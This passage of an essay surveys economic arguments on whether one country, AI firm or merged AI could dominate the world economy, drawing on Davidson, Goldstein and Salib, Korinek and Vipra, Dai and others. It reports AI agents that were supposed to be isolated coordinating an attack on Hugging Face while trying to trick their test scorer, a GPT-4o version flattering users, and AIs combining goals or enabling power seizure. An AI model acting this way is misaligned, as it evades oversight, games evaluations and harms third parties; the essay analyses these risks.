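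Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group could also seize power in the leading country, use obedient AIs to run the government and the economy, and block the trades that help others catch up. He says that of all the parts of the argument, he is least certain about diffusion.

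Much depends on whether copying speeds up as growth does, because a lag that is harmless at today's growth rates could let the leader dominate at much faster ones. Suppose a leading economy and the rest of the world would otherwise be equal in size, and copying keeps the rest of the world at most three years behind. At the full three-year lag, if output doubles every two years, the leader is 2.8 times as large as the rest of the world and has 74% of total output. If output doubles every six months, the leader is six doublings ahead and has more than 98%.

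### The precedent for later splits

If 51 people out of 100 equally rich ones can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson has four replies:

- Some people would take the risk, as those who stage coups do.
- Members who share an ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, might trust one another not to split again.
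- AI might make it possible for them to bind themselves to a promise.
- If the winner is a single country, its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

He finds the replies about ideology and government the most convincing. But the reply about government doesn't help an alliance, which is the version he considers most likely. By his figures, the United States would start with almost exactly half of the allied bloc's output, so its partners would have reason to worry about the next split.

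### A single company

A company could in principle follow the same route. Davidson imagines one that is the first to automate AI research and gets a temporary monopoly on frontier AI. It might protect that monopoly by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable regulation or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, but it would still need factories, machines and other physical capital to produce more than half of the world's output.

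Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, so no company could buy most of it. It would instead need capital that builds more capital. Suppose a company acquires $1 trillion of robots and factories and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. If this capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion in that time, more than everyone else has. If it doubles every two months, it reaches only about $23 trillion.

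Davidson originally expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, which would turn $1 trillion into $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later added a note saying that he should have measured growth from a later point, after a "software intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves itself through better software. AI would be much more capable by then and might design factories that multiply faster, so he now considers it more plausible that a company could outgrow the world. His overall judgement in the essay was that this was possible but unlikely.

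A company has one advantage over a country, which is that it can decide as a single body which sales would help its rivals catch up, and refuse them. But a company is subject to a government, which has strong national security reasons to intervene once the company's industrial power begins to look like military power.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models one part of this process, a loop in which better AI brings in more money, which buys more computing power, which produces better AI. The model applies to either a country's output or a single AI firm's revenue, and the paper treats the firm-level loop as already under way. However, buying chips with revenue is still far from owning factories that double every month.

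### A small country with a head start

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario of very fast AI progress, argued in the comments on Davidson's essay that a leader wouldn't need a large economy. He thought China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a six-month lead in an intelligence explosion and nobody attacked or embargoed it.

His main reason is that other countries would be too slow to copy the leader's technology. If AIs in the leading country are doing research at 100 times the normal speed, human engineers elsewhere will still take months or years to work out how its products function, and by then the products will be obsolete. He also expects fewer leaks, because AIs would do the sensitive work, leaving few humans for spies to recruit.

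Davidson replied that engineers elsewhere would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying a product at least as much as inventing one. Kokotajlo answered that AI six months out of date would be far too weak to keep up. Davidson accepted that this could be true while AI was improving that quickly, but he expected progress to slow eventually and other countries to then have roughly equal AI. If factories still took years to multiply, those countries would have time to catch up. He also pointed out that a company like ASML could wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead of giving the leader most of the profits.

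The two agree that a leader would win if it got more than half of the world's useful physical capital before its rivals' AI caught up, but they disagree about how likely that is. Israel produces roughly 0.5% of world output. To reach half in six months, if output elsewhere stayed the same, it would have to double its output about every 24 days. Kokotajlo conceded that his example would fail if the United States had more than ten times as much computing power as Israel, because the United States would then catch up quickly.

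### What economists expect

Most economists forecast nothing close to this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast was for the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year. The survey also asked about a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI by 2030 outperforms all software engineers and robots can do every task in an automated factory. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%.

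At those rates, no country would outgrow the world soon. If the American economy grew by 3.5% a year and the rest of the world's by 2.5%, the United States would need about 113 years to go from a quarter of world output to half. If American growth were 7% instead, it would need about 26 years.

The economists' reasons included the time it takes to build power stations and data centres, jobs where human labour still limits output, and the decades that passed before electricity and computers raised productivity. Companies needed people to redesign factories around electric motors, so the comparison with electricity is weaker evidence if AI can handle its own adoption. Slow construction is harder to dismiss, because an AI would also have to wait for power stations to be built. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that researchers can usefully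 split research into only a limited number of simultaneous tasks, which weakens the usual case for explosive growth.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also examines whether AI could cause a second Great Divergence. The first was the period when industrialising nations pulled away economically from the rest of the world. The paper's collected estimates of how much AI will raise the level of output range from about 1% to 45%, mostly over ten years. Even if the United States gained the full 45% and no other country gained anything, its share of world output would rise only from 25% to about 33%.

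But the Council mostly leaves AGI, the case that matters for Davidson's argument, out of its analysis. The Council does cite a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which output grows by 45% a year once machines can do every human task. If one country grew at that rate while the others grew by 2.5%, its share of world output would rise from a quarter to a half in just over three years.

Current data points more to a gap between rich and poor countries than to a single winner. In the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), the AI company Anthropic found that use of its models rises strongly with national income, and warned that AI could reverse poorer countries' recent progress in catching up. The Council of Economic Advisers ranks the United States first on most measures of AI, China second and the European Union third. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment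 in 2024, against $9 billion in China, although the Council also cites an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending for 2025.

American policy doesn't yet resemble the effort that Davidson describes. The Council says the administration wants "global dominance through technology exports", and it praises a partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar. Exports could make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but they also put the technology in foreign factories, where others can learn to copy it.

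## The view that AI is a winner-take-all market

A company might supply nearly all of the world's AI without outgrowing the world economy, because the market has room for only one supplier. Economists have described three ways this can happen. A large firm can spread its fixed costs over more customers than a small one. People may choose a product because others already use it. And a firm with more users may learn more from them and so build a better product. Each produces a monopoly only if it is strong enough, so the argument depends on how strong these effects are in AI.

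### Fixed costs

In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), the legal scholar Tejas Narechania based the case for a winner-take-all market on costs. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Training a model is expensive, but answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost of an answer keeps falling as customers join. Economists call such costs subadditive, meaning that C(Q1 + Q2) is less than C(Q1) + C(Q2), where C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q. Narechania wrote that machine-learning applications "seem computationally subadditive". Goldstein and Salib quote and dispute this passage in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026).

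Subadditive costs don't by themselves keep a second firm out. Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion training models of the same quality. One company could have served everyone for $1 billion less, so the market is a natural monopoly in the strict sense. But the second company will still enter if it expects to earn its $1 billion back.

A textbook model that goes back to Augustin Cournot shows when AI would be a winner-take-all market. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price adjusts until customers buy all of it. Suppose that customers spend a total of R on AI whatever the price, and that every unit costs the same to produce. Each of n identical firms then takes in R/n, spends R(n − 1)/n² on production and keeps R/n². With each new entrant, the firms therefore split the market into smaller shares and earn lower profit margins.

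| Number of firms | What each firm keeps | If R is $13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | R/4 | $3.25 billion |
| 3 | R/9 | $1.44 billion |
| 4 | R/16 | $0.81 billion |
| 5 | R/25 | $0.52 billion |

A second firm stays out only if entry costs more than a quarter of R. The $13 billion in the table is OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025, which Goldstein and Salib compare with a speculative estimate of $1 billion for training GPT-5. Even if OpenAI's revenue were the whole market, there would be room for three firms. They conclude that training costs should be compared with the size of the market, and that they are small by that measure even though they look large in dollars.

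The fixed cost includes more than one training run, though. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading developers lose money, mainly, they say, because they spend on research and growth. But if a company has to keep doing research to keep its customers, that research is a cost of being in the market. If staying at the frontier cost $4 billion a year in total, a market of $13 billion a year would have room for only one firm.

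The number of firms the market can support also depends on whether entry costs grow faster than revenue. In this model, the largest number of firms that can cover an entry cost F is the square root of R/F, rounded down, where R is revenue. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models has roughly tripled each year. Suppose the entry cost starts at $1 billion and triples every year, while revenue starts at $13 billion and doubles. The market has room for three firms at first, two after a year and one after three years. If revenue also triples, there is room for three firms throughout. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of training increasingly pushes the market towards natural monopoly, but they consider it unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

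### Price wars and spending races

Competition is much harsher if firms sell identical products and compete on price, as in Joseph Bertrand's model. Every customer buys from the cheaper firm, so each firm undercuts the other until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer. At that price, neither recovers any of its fixed cost. A newcomer that foresees this will stay out even if entry costs very little, and the firm already in the market can then charge a monopoly price.

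A shortage of computing power and differences between products could both limit a price war in AI. A company with no spare chips can't take all of its rival's customers by cutting its price. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) includes this constraint in its model of the AI market, where it helps keep prices above cost. Goldstein and Salib point out that some users find the personality of Anthropic's Claude less frustrating than that of ChatGPT, and that one model may be better at mathematics while another writes better code. Customers with different tastes may keep several companies in business even if one product is better or cheaper on average.

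Korinek and Vipra thought that AI competition in November 2024 was close to Bertrand's model, because prices barely covered the cost of running the models. On a public ranking based on users' votes, OpenAI's top model had about a 55% chance of beating the second-ranked model, Google's, on a given request, and about a 58% chance of beating the fourth-ranked model. These near-even odds could mean that the models were almost identical, which would make a price war likely, or that users wanted different things.

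Companies keep entering the market despite fierce price competition. Korinek and Vipra compare them to the internet platforms of the early 2000s, which accepted years of losses because each hoped to end up with a monopoly. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, offers another explanation. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in AI developers, which spend much of the money renting computers from the same three companies. Because these investors are also the suppliers, they have less reason to complain about high spending. If either explanation is right, the market has more developers than its profits would support, and some may disappear when investors become less patient.

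The economist John Sutton described a different obstacle in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A bigger market normally has room for more firms. But where firms win customers by spending on quality, through research or advertising, they may spend more as the market grows. That raises the cost of competing, so the market can stay concentrated however large it becomes.

A simple model, different from Sutton's, illustrates this. Suppose firms divide a pool of profit in proportion to each one's research spending raised to a power g. If g is above 1, a little extra spending wins a more than proportional amount of business, and at most g/(g − 1) firms can cover their research costs. When g is 1.5, the limit is three firms, each spending a third of the pool on research. If the pool becomes ten times as large, the limit is still three firms, each spending ten times as much. When g is 2, the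 limit is two firms, and when g is above 2, it is one.

This weakens the comparison of today's training costs with the size of the market, because those costs may grow as the market does. But unless customers respond very strongly to research spending, Sutton's argument implies a handful of large firms rather than one.

### Following a few months behind

Goldstein and Salib's main reply is that a company doesn't need the best model to compete. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, which was the leading model in 2023. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a better model whose training cost just over $5 million. That figure doesn't include the cost of the research behind V3, but other companies can now use what DeepSeek published.

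Goldstein and Salib also cite an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million to match in two years. If the cost of laying railway track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century, they suggest, a rival could have waited a few years, built a second line cheaply and competed on price. They argue that the leader in AI can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no freely available model can yet do.

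Performance also rises slowly with computing power, which helps a follower that spends less stay close. Under the power laws that researchers have found, a large cut in the computing power used for training only modestly increases a model's prediction errors. But a small technical difference could still be worth a lot of money if it determines whether an AI can finish a task without supervision. Zhang and Zhang assume that economic value rises at an accelerating rate as models improve, while Goldstein and Salib assume that "nearly as good" is good enough for many customers. Less of the market is left for followers when the value of the newest model rises faster.

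### Self-reinforcing adoption

A product can also win because it is already popular. The economist Brian Arthur modelled this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone benefits more from a technology that many others already use.

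Suppose customers choose between two technologies, A and B. Getting the one they prefer is worth 10 points to them, and each existing user of a technology adds 1 point to its value. At first, everyone chooses their favourite. But once A has 11 more users than B, even people who prefer B are better off with A, so every later customer chooses A. Chance alone will eventually give one technology such a lead, after 121 customers on average. Nobody can predict which technology will win, and it may not be the better one. If preferences are worth 100 points instead, the average wait rises to about 10,000 customers. If existing users add no value, neither technology ever takes over.

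Arthur also worked on urn models with the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski. In a simple urn model, the urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, then repeats this many times. The balls represent customers, and each colour's chance of winning the next customer equals its current share of customers.

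Other versions make the chance depend more or less strongly on market share. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (Catovic, 2026) uses one for apps, in which an app's chance of attracting attention depends on its quality and on its existing popularity raised to some power. The table shows how the exponent changes the result for two equally good products.

| Exponent on popularity | Leader's chance of the next customer with a 60% share | With an 80% share | Eventual result |
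|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 67% | Shares even out |
| 1 | 60% | 80% | Shares settle at random values |
| 2 | 69% | 94% | One product takes nearly everything |

The threshold is therefore an exponent of 1. At exactly 1, if each product starts with one customer, every final division of the market is equally likely. There is a 50% chance that one product ends up with at least 75% of the customers, and a 20% chance that one gets at least 90%.

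If one product is better than the other, it can come close to a monopoly even when the exponent is below the threshold of 1. Suppose that 60% of customers would choose the better product if both were equally popular. Its share settles at 69% with an exponent of 0.5 and at 98% with an exponent of 0.9. The winner then depends on quality rather than early luck, so a rival that builds a better product can take over the market.

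Catovic's evidence comes from markets where creating a product costs very little. Among American App Store publishers that earn money, the top 1% take about 94% of the revenue. That is extremely unequal, but the top 1% still includes many publishers. Frontier AI has far fewer competitors and much higher entry costs, so the app figures are weak evidence of whether one developer will win.

Having more users seems to do little directly to make an AI service more useful. Korinek and Vipra contrast ChatGPT with a social network, which is useless without other members. They give more weight to habit, since people tend to stay with a service they know, and flat monthly fees discourage them from paying for several. Business customers may switch more readily. Grogan claims that a company can move its software from one developer's model to another's in an afternoon.

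Stronger reinforcement could still develop if a chatbot became a platform for other companies' software. Users would then choose the chatbot with the most add-ons, and programmers would write add-ons for the chatbot with the most users. Korinek and Vipra suggest that OpenAI may have taken a first step toward this by letting people create their own versions of ChatGPT. People created more than 100,000 of them within a year. None of these authors measures how strongly AI customers respond to market share, which an urn model requires.

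Customers in Arthur's model also never switch products, while many AI customers could leave at the end of the month. Even networks can lose their users quickly. Goldstein and Salib give the example of MySpace, which collapsed after Facebook entered the market.

### Data from users

AI companies can use their customers' conversations and corrections to improve their models. A better model attracts more customers, who supply more data, which improves the model again. Zhang and Zhang formalize this loop as part of a theory of "digital intelligence capital", their term for a company's stock of AI capability.

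The strength of the loop depends on η (eta), which is how much useful training data a company gets from each unit of usage, and μ (mu), which is how quickly old data loses its value. According to Proposition 9.1 in the paper, early advantages fade and several companies survive if η/μ is below a critical value, but above that value any small lead grows until one company has the whole market.

The proposition depends on several assumptions:

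- Each company learns only from its own users.
- Customers respond strongly to quality. With four companies, one that becomes 1% more capable gains nearly 2% more business.
- Extra computing power is a poor substitute for data.
- Doubling both computing power and data more than doubles the capability a company produces.

Zhang and Zhang tested the proposition by simulating their own model, not on market data. They simulated four companies over 20 years, gave one of them 10% more data at the start, and tried values of η/μ from 0.5 to 2.5. The companies' market shares evened out when η/μ was below about 1.5, and one company took almost the whole market when it was higher. Zhang and Zhang chose their standard value for AI, 1.2, because it lies below this threshold, not because anyone had measured it.

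The mathematics doesn't support the figure of 1.5. With the paper's own values, and with Q for a company's usage and D for its stock of data, the condition for a monopoly is

(η × Q)/(μ × D) × 1.58 > 0.6

The proposition starts from a balanced state, in which new data replaces the data that goes out of date, so η × Q equals μ × D. The fraction is then 1, and the condition becomes 1.58 > 0.6, which is true for any ratio of η to μ. The formula therefore has no critical ratio, and it predicts a monopoly even in the standard case that the paper calls stable.

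The paper also uses the 0.6 inconsistently. It represents the force that is supposed to hold the companies together, but elsewhere in the paper it measures how much faster a company's capability loses value when the company falls behind, which would drive the companies apart.

The loop is plausible, but its strength depends on how much user data improves a model. Korinek and Vipra say that such data is not the main source of quality gains, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that lagging firms can benefit if the returns to extra data fall quickly enough. Suppose the leader has ten times as many users and ten times as much data as its rival. Both companies then double their data in the same time, so if every doubling adds the same amount of quality, the gap between them stays the same. The rival catches up only if each doubling improves quality less than the one before.

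Goldstein and Salib go further and call user data irrelevant "to a first approximation". Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. Engineers can create good problems and a way to check the answers without any customers. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as happened in 2025, when OpenAI had trouble with a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

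That is a strong objection to the loop as it worked for earlier chatbots, though training methods could change again. Goldstein and Salib imagine an AI learning an electrician's work by watching video and directing a person's hands. If the most useful lessons came from such jobs, the company with the most customers might again learn the most. They reply that a developer might pay people for these lessons, and then money would matter more than having customers.

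Korinek and Vipra add that recursive self-improvement could give one developer a monopoly. Self-improvement doesn't require users, so this could happen even if network effects are weak and user data gives developers little advantage.

### An electricity company or a search engine

The market has already moved away from monopoly once. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear lead. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models ranked above the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's company xAI reached the top three only 17 months after it was founded, which suggests that anyone with enough money could enter.

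Spending on generative AI was much more concentrated than the technology. At the end of 2023, 39% of it went to OpenAI and another 30% to Microsoft, which was selling products based on OpenAI's models. Google had 7%. The early internet platforms also competed fiercely for years before most failed, so the number of competitors today isn't enough to predict how the market will end up.

Grogan expects AI models to become a commodity, like electricity. Free models keep improving, and developers publish many of the techniques needed to build them. He therefore expects the profits to go to companies with private data, experience running AI in important jobs, and their customers' trust. He argues that early electric utilities made a great deal of economic activity possible but earned only a regulated return.

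The comparison with electricity suggests that a company can provide something everyone needs without getting most of the wealth or any right to govern. It doesn't rule out a market with a single supplier in each area. A local electricity network is a standard example of a natural monopoly, since nobody wants two sets of cables in the same street.

Grogan's own figures also count against the idea that models are already interchangeable. DeepSeek released its free R1 model in January 2025, yet Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from about $3 billion in May to $9 billion at the end of the year. Many customers evidently thought a paid model offered something the free ones lacked.

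Chip supply has been the part of the AI industry closest to a monopoly. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Goldstein and Salib agree that the chip market is more concentrated than the market for models, but note that Google, AMD and Intel are trying to enter it. A dominant chip maker could take much of the profit from AI while its customers kept running many competing systems.

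### Four technology markets

Older technology markets show that high fixed costs can lead to quite different results. The shares below are rounded industry estimates for 2025. They measure worldwide use, except for cloud computing, where they measure spending.

| Market | Approximate shares |
|---|---|
| Web search | Google 90% |
| Desktop operating systems | Microsoft Windows 70% |
| Cloud computing | Amazon 30%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% |
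| Mobile operating systems | Android 72%, Apple's iOS 27% |

Google came to dominate web search and Microsoft came to dominate desktop operating systems, for different reasons. Google learned from the results that people clicked on, and it paid phone makers and browser companies to make it the default. Programmers wrote for Windows because it had the most users, and their programs attracted more users.

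Cloud computing didn't tip to a single supplier, although data centres are enormously expensive to build. Customers gain little from each other's presence, large customers often spread their work over several suppliers, and each supplier needs more machines as it grows. Mobile operating systems have strong network effects, but most important apps exist for both Android and the iPhone, and enough people prefer Apple's devices to sustain two systems. The market still had room for only two, and Microsoft tried and failed to become the third.

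AI's costs look more like those of cloud computing, because serving twice as many customers takes roughly twice as many chips. The AI market could become more like search if user data turned out to be important, or if phone and office software made one company's model the default. Google and Microsoft have already added AI to their email and office programs. The market could become more like Windows if programmers started writing software that worked with only one model. At present, cloud computing seems the best of the four comparisons, which suggests a market with a few large suppliers.

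Even when a market tips to one company, that company rarely dominates it worldwide. Google has a very small share of the search market in China, where it closed its local search service in 2010 after a dispute over censorship. A government that feared dependence on a foreign AI company could pay for a domestic one, even if running two companies cost more than running one.

### What a monopolist still can't do

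A company that sold nearly all of the world's AI would still have to obey the law. In 2001 an American appeals court upheld a finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. In 2024 another court ruled that Google had done the same in search, and a year later the judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. Zhang and Zhang recommend a similar remedy for AI, since sharing would weaken the leader's data advantage. They doubt that breaking up the company would work, because one of the pieces could become a monopoly again.

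The American government has already shown that it will confront a leading AI developer. Grogan describes how, in early 2026, it demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government threatened to compel the company under a law written for emergencies, then ordered federal agencies to stop using its systems and declared it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The government could turn to other suppliers. If Anthropic had been a monopolist, cutting it off would have been much more disruptive, but the government would also have had a stronger reason to take control of it.

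New competitors also limit a monopolist's power, and they stand to gain more when its prices are higher. They may come from another market. Windows still runs most desktop computers, but many people now do most of their computing on phones that run Apple's or Google's software.

Korinek and Vipra warn that concentration could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power if AI becomes able to do any work that people can. The market for AI would then be the whole economy, and a government might depend on one company to run its offices, power stations and even its army. A company in that position might be able to ignore a court order. The company's power would come from how much its AI could do and how hard that AI was to replace, as well as from its market share.

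The monopolist would also depend on its customers for money. If it kept its best model for itself, it would lose the income from selling that model, and customers who wanted a better model than its second-best would have a reason to pay another company to build one.

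## The view that many AIs merge into one

One AI could also come to run everything without defeating anybody, if AIs did better by combining than by staying separate. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, made two arguments of this kind in 2019. The first is that copies of one AI could run far larger organisations than people can. The second is that AIs with different goals could combine those goals and act as a single agent.

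### Why firms stop growing

In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) asked why one firm doesn't produce everything. Buying on the market has costs, because a buyer has to find a supplier, agree a price and enforce the contract. A firm avoids these costs by telling its own employees what to do. But directing people gets harder as their number rises, so a firm grows only until having its employees do one more task costs as much as paying a supplier to do it.

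Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, attributes much of this difficulty to people wanting different things. Employees shirk, hide bad news and compete for promotion, and managers spend time checking on them. Copies of an AI that all served the same person would have no reason to do any of this, so a company staffed by them could keep growing. Considering output alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't control the whole economy. Bostrom had made a similar point in *Superintelligence*, adding that an AI with perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for rivals to poach or bribe.

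Size has to bring some benefit too. Besides the spreading of fixed costs, Dai mentions the gain from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose one monopolist sells batteries to another, which makes cars. Neither has any other costs, and at a price of P customers buy 12 − P cars. The battery maker does best by charging 6, the car maker then charges 9, and they sell three cars for a joint profit of 27. If they merge, the car division gets its batteries at cost, charges 6 and sells six cars for a profit of 36, and customers pay less. Human-run companies could make the same gain, but they would also have a larger organisation to manage.

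### How large an AI-run firm could get

A simple model shows how much cheaper coordination would matter. Suppose that each worker in a firm of n workers produces n^0.1, so larger firms are slightly more productive, and that coordination costs c × n per worker, because everyone has more colleagues to deal with. Net output per worker is then

n^0.1 − c × n

which is highest when n = (0.1/c)^(1/0.9).

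| Coordination cost c | Best number of workers | Net output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | about 2,150 | 1.94 |
| 0.00001 | about 27,800 | 2.50 |
| 0.000001 | about 359,000 | 3.23 |

Cutting c tenfold makes the best size about 13 times as large but raises net output per worker by only 29%. The best size is unlimited only as c goes to zero, but because the world economy is finite, one firm could be the best arrangement before then. Walmart has about 2.1 million employees. If that is its best size today, c would have to fall roughly 800-fold before the best size reached 3.5 billion workers, about the world's present workforce. The exponent of 0.1 is invented, so these figures only illustrate the argument.

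The effect on firm size depends on how much of c comes from conflicting aims. If the share is 90%, removing those conflicts cuts c tenfold and firms grow 13-fold. If it is half, firms only about double. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in the comments on Dai's essay. In the large companies where he had worked, his aims hadn't clashed with the company's, but the company's plan was too big and complicated for him to understand. An AI's copies might have the same trouble.

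Dai replied with an idea from Robin Hanson. A giant firm could let each division operate like a separate company, and its chief executive would step in only when coordination brought a clear gain, such as by having the battery division sell to the car division at cost. The firm should then do at least as well as its divisions would separately. Shah objected that without outside competitors, it would be harder to tell which divisions were badly run. Dai thought separate accounts would reveal that, but Shah pointed out that if a division had become a monopoly, the firm would have nobody to replace it with.

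By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicting aims are the larger problem. Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had said that even agents with perfectly matched values can coordinate badly.

Hanson's remark has some experimental support. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025), cites two studies of teams of AI agents. Cemri and colleagues found that teams of language-model agents often failed to beat a strong single agent and were sometimes less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues found that one search agent outperformed several working together. Agents on such teams normally work on the same task, so conflicting aims are unlikely to explain most of the failures. But the studies date from 2025, and newer models may coordinate better.

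METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test that July. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated used a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The incident shows that hundreds of AIs can coordinate, but not that copies of one model are especially able to, because the agents ran on several models and many had the same aim of tricking the program that scored their tests.

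### Knowledge that is hard to centralise

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason why nobody could run a whole economy from one place. In a 1945 essay, he argued that the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows what a regular customer likes, and a haulier knows which trucks are travelling half empty. Much of this changes from day to day, and people may be unable to put it into words. Hayek therefore thought the people on the spot should make the decisions.

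In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) quotes Hayek's description of this knowledge as the kind that "cannot enter into statistics". If Hayek was right, even an extremely powerful language model would miss it. But Acemoglu doubts that markets will keep information dispersed, because a few very large companies lead AI development and make their money by centralising information.

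Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's case by turning local knowledge into data that a headquarters can collect, and by letting the headquarters process much more of that data. Their model compares a chain in which the headquarters owns all the shops with one in which each local manager owns a shop. Ownership matters because people put more effort into a business when they keep more of what they produce.

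The result depends on four quantities. N is the number of managers, and K is the number of shops that the headquarters can keep track of. λ (lambda) measures how many times more valuable effort becomes when the headquarters coordinates a shop with the others. α (alpha) is the fraction of a manager's contribution that the manager could still achieve without the headquarters. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

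λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

In a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, if the headquarters can keep track of only 20 cafés, λ has to be above about 6 for the model to favour central ownership. If AI lets the headquarters keep track of all 100, λ has to be above only about 1.2. Both figures assume that local knowledge can be transferred. If it can't, the model favours local ownership however large λ is, which is Hayek's conclusion.

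In the model, managers can work together only through the headquarters, not by making deals with each other. Café owners who shared a supplier or traded spare stock would get some of the benefits of coordination without an owner above them. Hayek's alternative to a planner was a market in which people make such deals, guided by prices, so the model doesn't fully test his argument.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe firms that used older technology to centralise decisions. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to instruct each shop when to mix dough and give away samples. Walmart's headquarters used sales data to decide what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. This is reasonable evidence that information technology can make large firms larger, though four retailers with 40% of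 one country's sales are far from a single firm that controls everything.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Avi Goldfarb points out that knowledge can also flow from the center outward. Staff at a franchise's headquarters often know things that its local managers don't, particularly about marketing and supply chains. If AI let a restaurant owner forecast demand as well as they can, the owner might no longer need the franchise. Goldfarb also cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well at an innovation task as teams without it. The direction in which knowledge flows probably depends on who can get good AI, and Goldfarb expects it to spread quickly, as personal computers and the internet did.

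Hayek's argument is weaker against Dai's giant firm than against a human planner. The firm could put a copy of its AI in every shop, and the copies would make millions of separate decisions using local knowledge, without sending that knowledge anywhere. They would still need to know what flour or electricity was worth elsewhere, which people today learn from market prices. Divisions that charged one another for supplies could produce similar prices, and copies with the same goals would have no reason to lie about their costs.

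### Competition law and competition between countries

Even if giant firms were more efficient, governments might not allow them. Shah expected competition law to keep limiting companies. He worried more that a government no longer controlled by its people would use AI to centralise power.

Dai answered that countries limit monopolies partly because monopolies make their economies less efficient. If AI made monopolies more efficient instead, countries that kept the limits would fall behind. Some might put all their productive resources under one AI, perhaps one loyal to a supreme leader, and outcompete the rest. Dai recalled that many people in the West favoured central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs, and admitted that this example is also a warning against predicting the future from theory.

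Shah asked what countries compete on. An inefficient company goes bankrupt, but an inefficient country usually survives, so nothing forces it to copy the most efficient one. Dai thought such a country would gradually lose influence over the future. Shah agreed that military competition would put real pressure on countries to centralise, and Dai accepted that voters' fear of concentrated power would persist where it already has political force.

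The firm-size model gives a rough idea of the pressure. With c at 0.000001, a country that capped its firms at 27,800 workers, about a thirteenth of the best size, would lose roughly 15% of its output per worker. Output per worker already differs by more than that among rich democracies, and the less productive ones have kept their own laws. The pressure would be much stronger if larger firms also made the economy grow faster, because the gap would then widen every year.

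Economies of scale also can't explain why one particular AI would win. If ten countries have equally good AI, each can put its economy under copies of its own AI, and the world then has ten dominant AIs. For scale to concentrate power in one place, the leader probably also needs much better AI than its rivals.

In the model, the largest economy gains most from removing the limits on size, which a defender of Dai's argument could point out, but the advantage is small. With no coordination costs, an economy with 50% more workers produces only about 4% more per worker. This advantage might grow into a decisive lead if the country kept reinvesting it faster than others could copy its methods, but that is the same argument as the one about outgrowing the world.

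### How two AIs could combine their goals

Dai's second argument doesn't require a leader, and it applies to AIs that aren't copies of each other. In *trade or merge?*, a post to an online mailing list, Dai (2008) compared two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. The companies can trade, but then they have to bargain, enforce contracts and guess what the other is hiding. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get employees to serve the company's interests. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better than companies, since two AIs could build a third to pursue the goals of both.

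The usual proposal is for the new AI to maximise a weighted sum of the two original utility functions:

U = w × U1 + (1 − w) × U2

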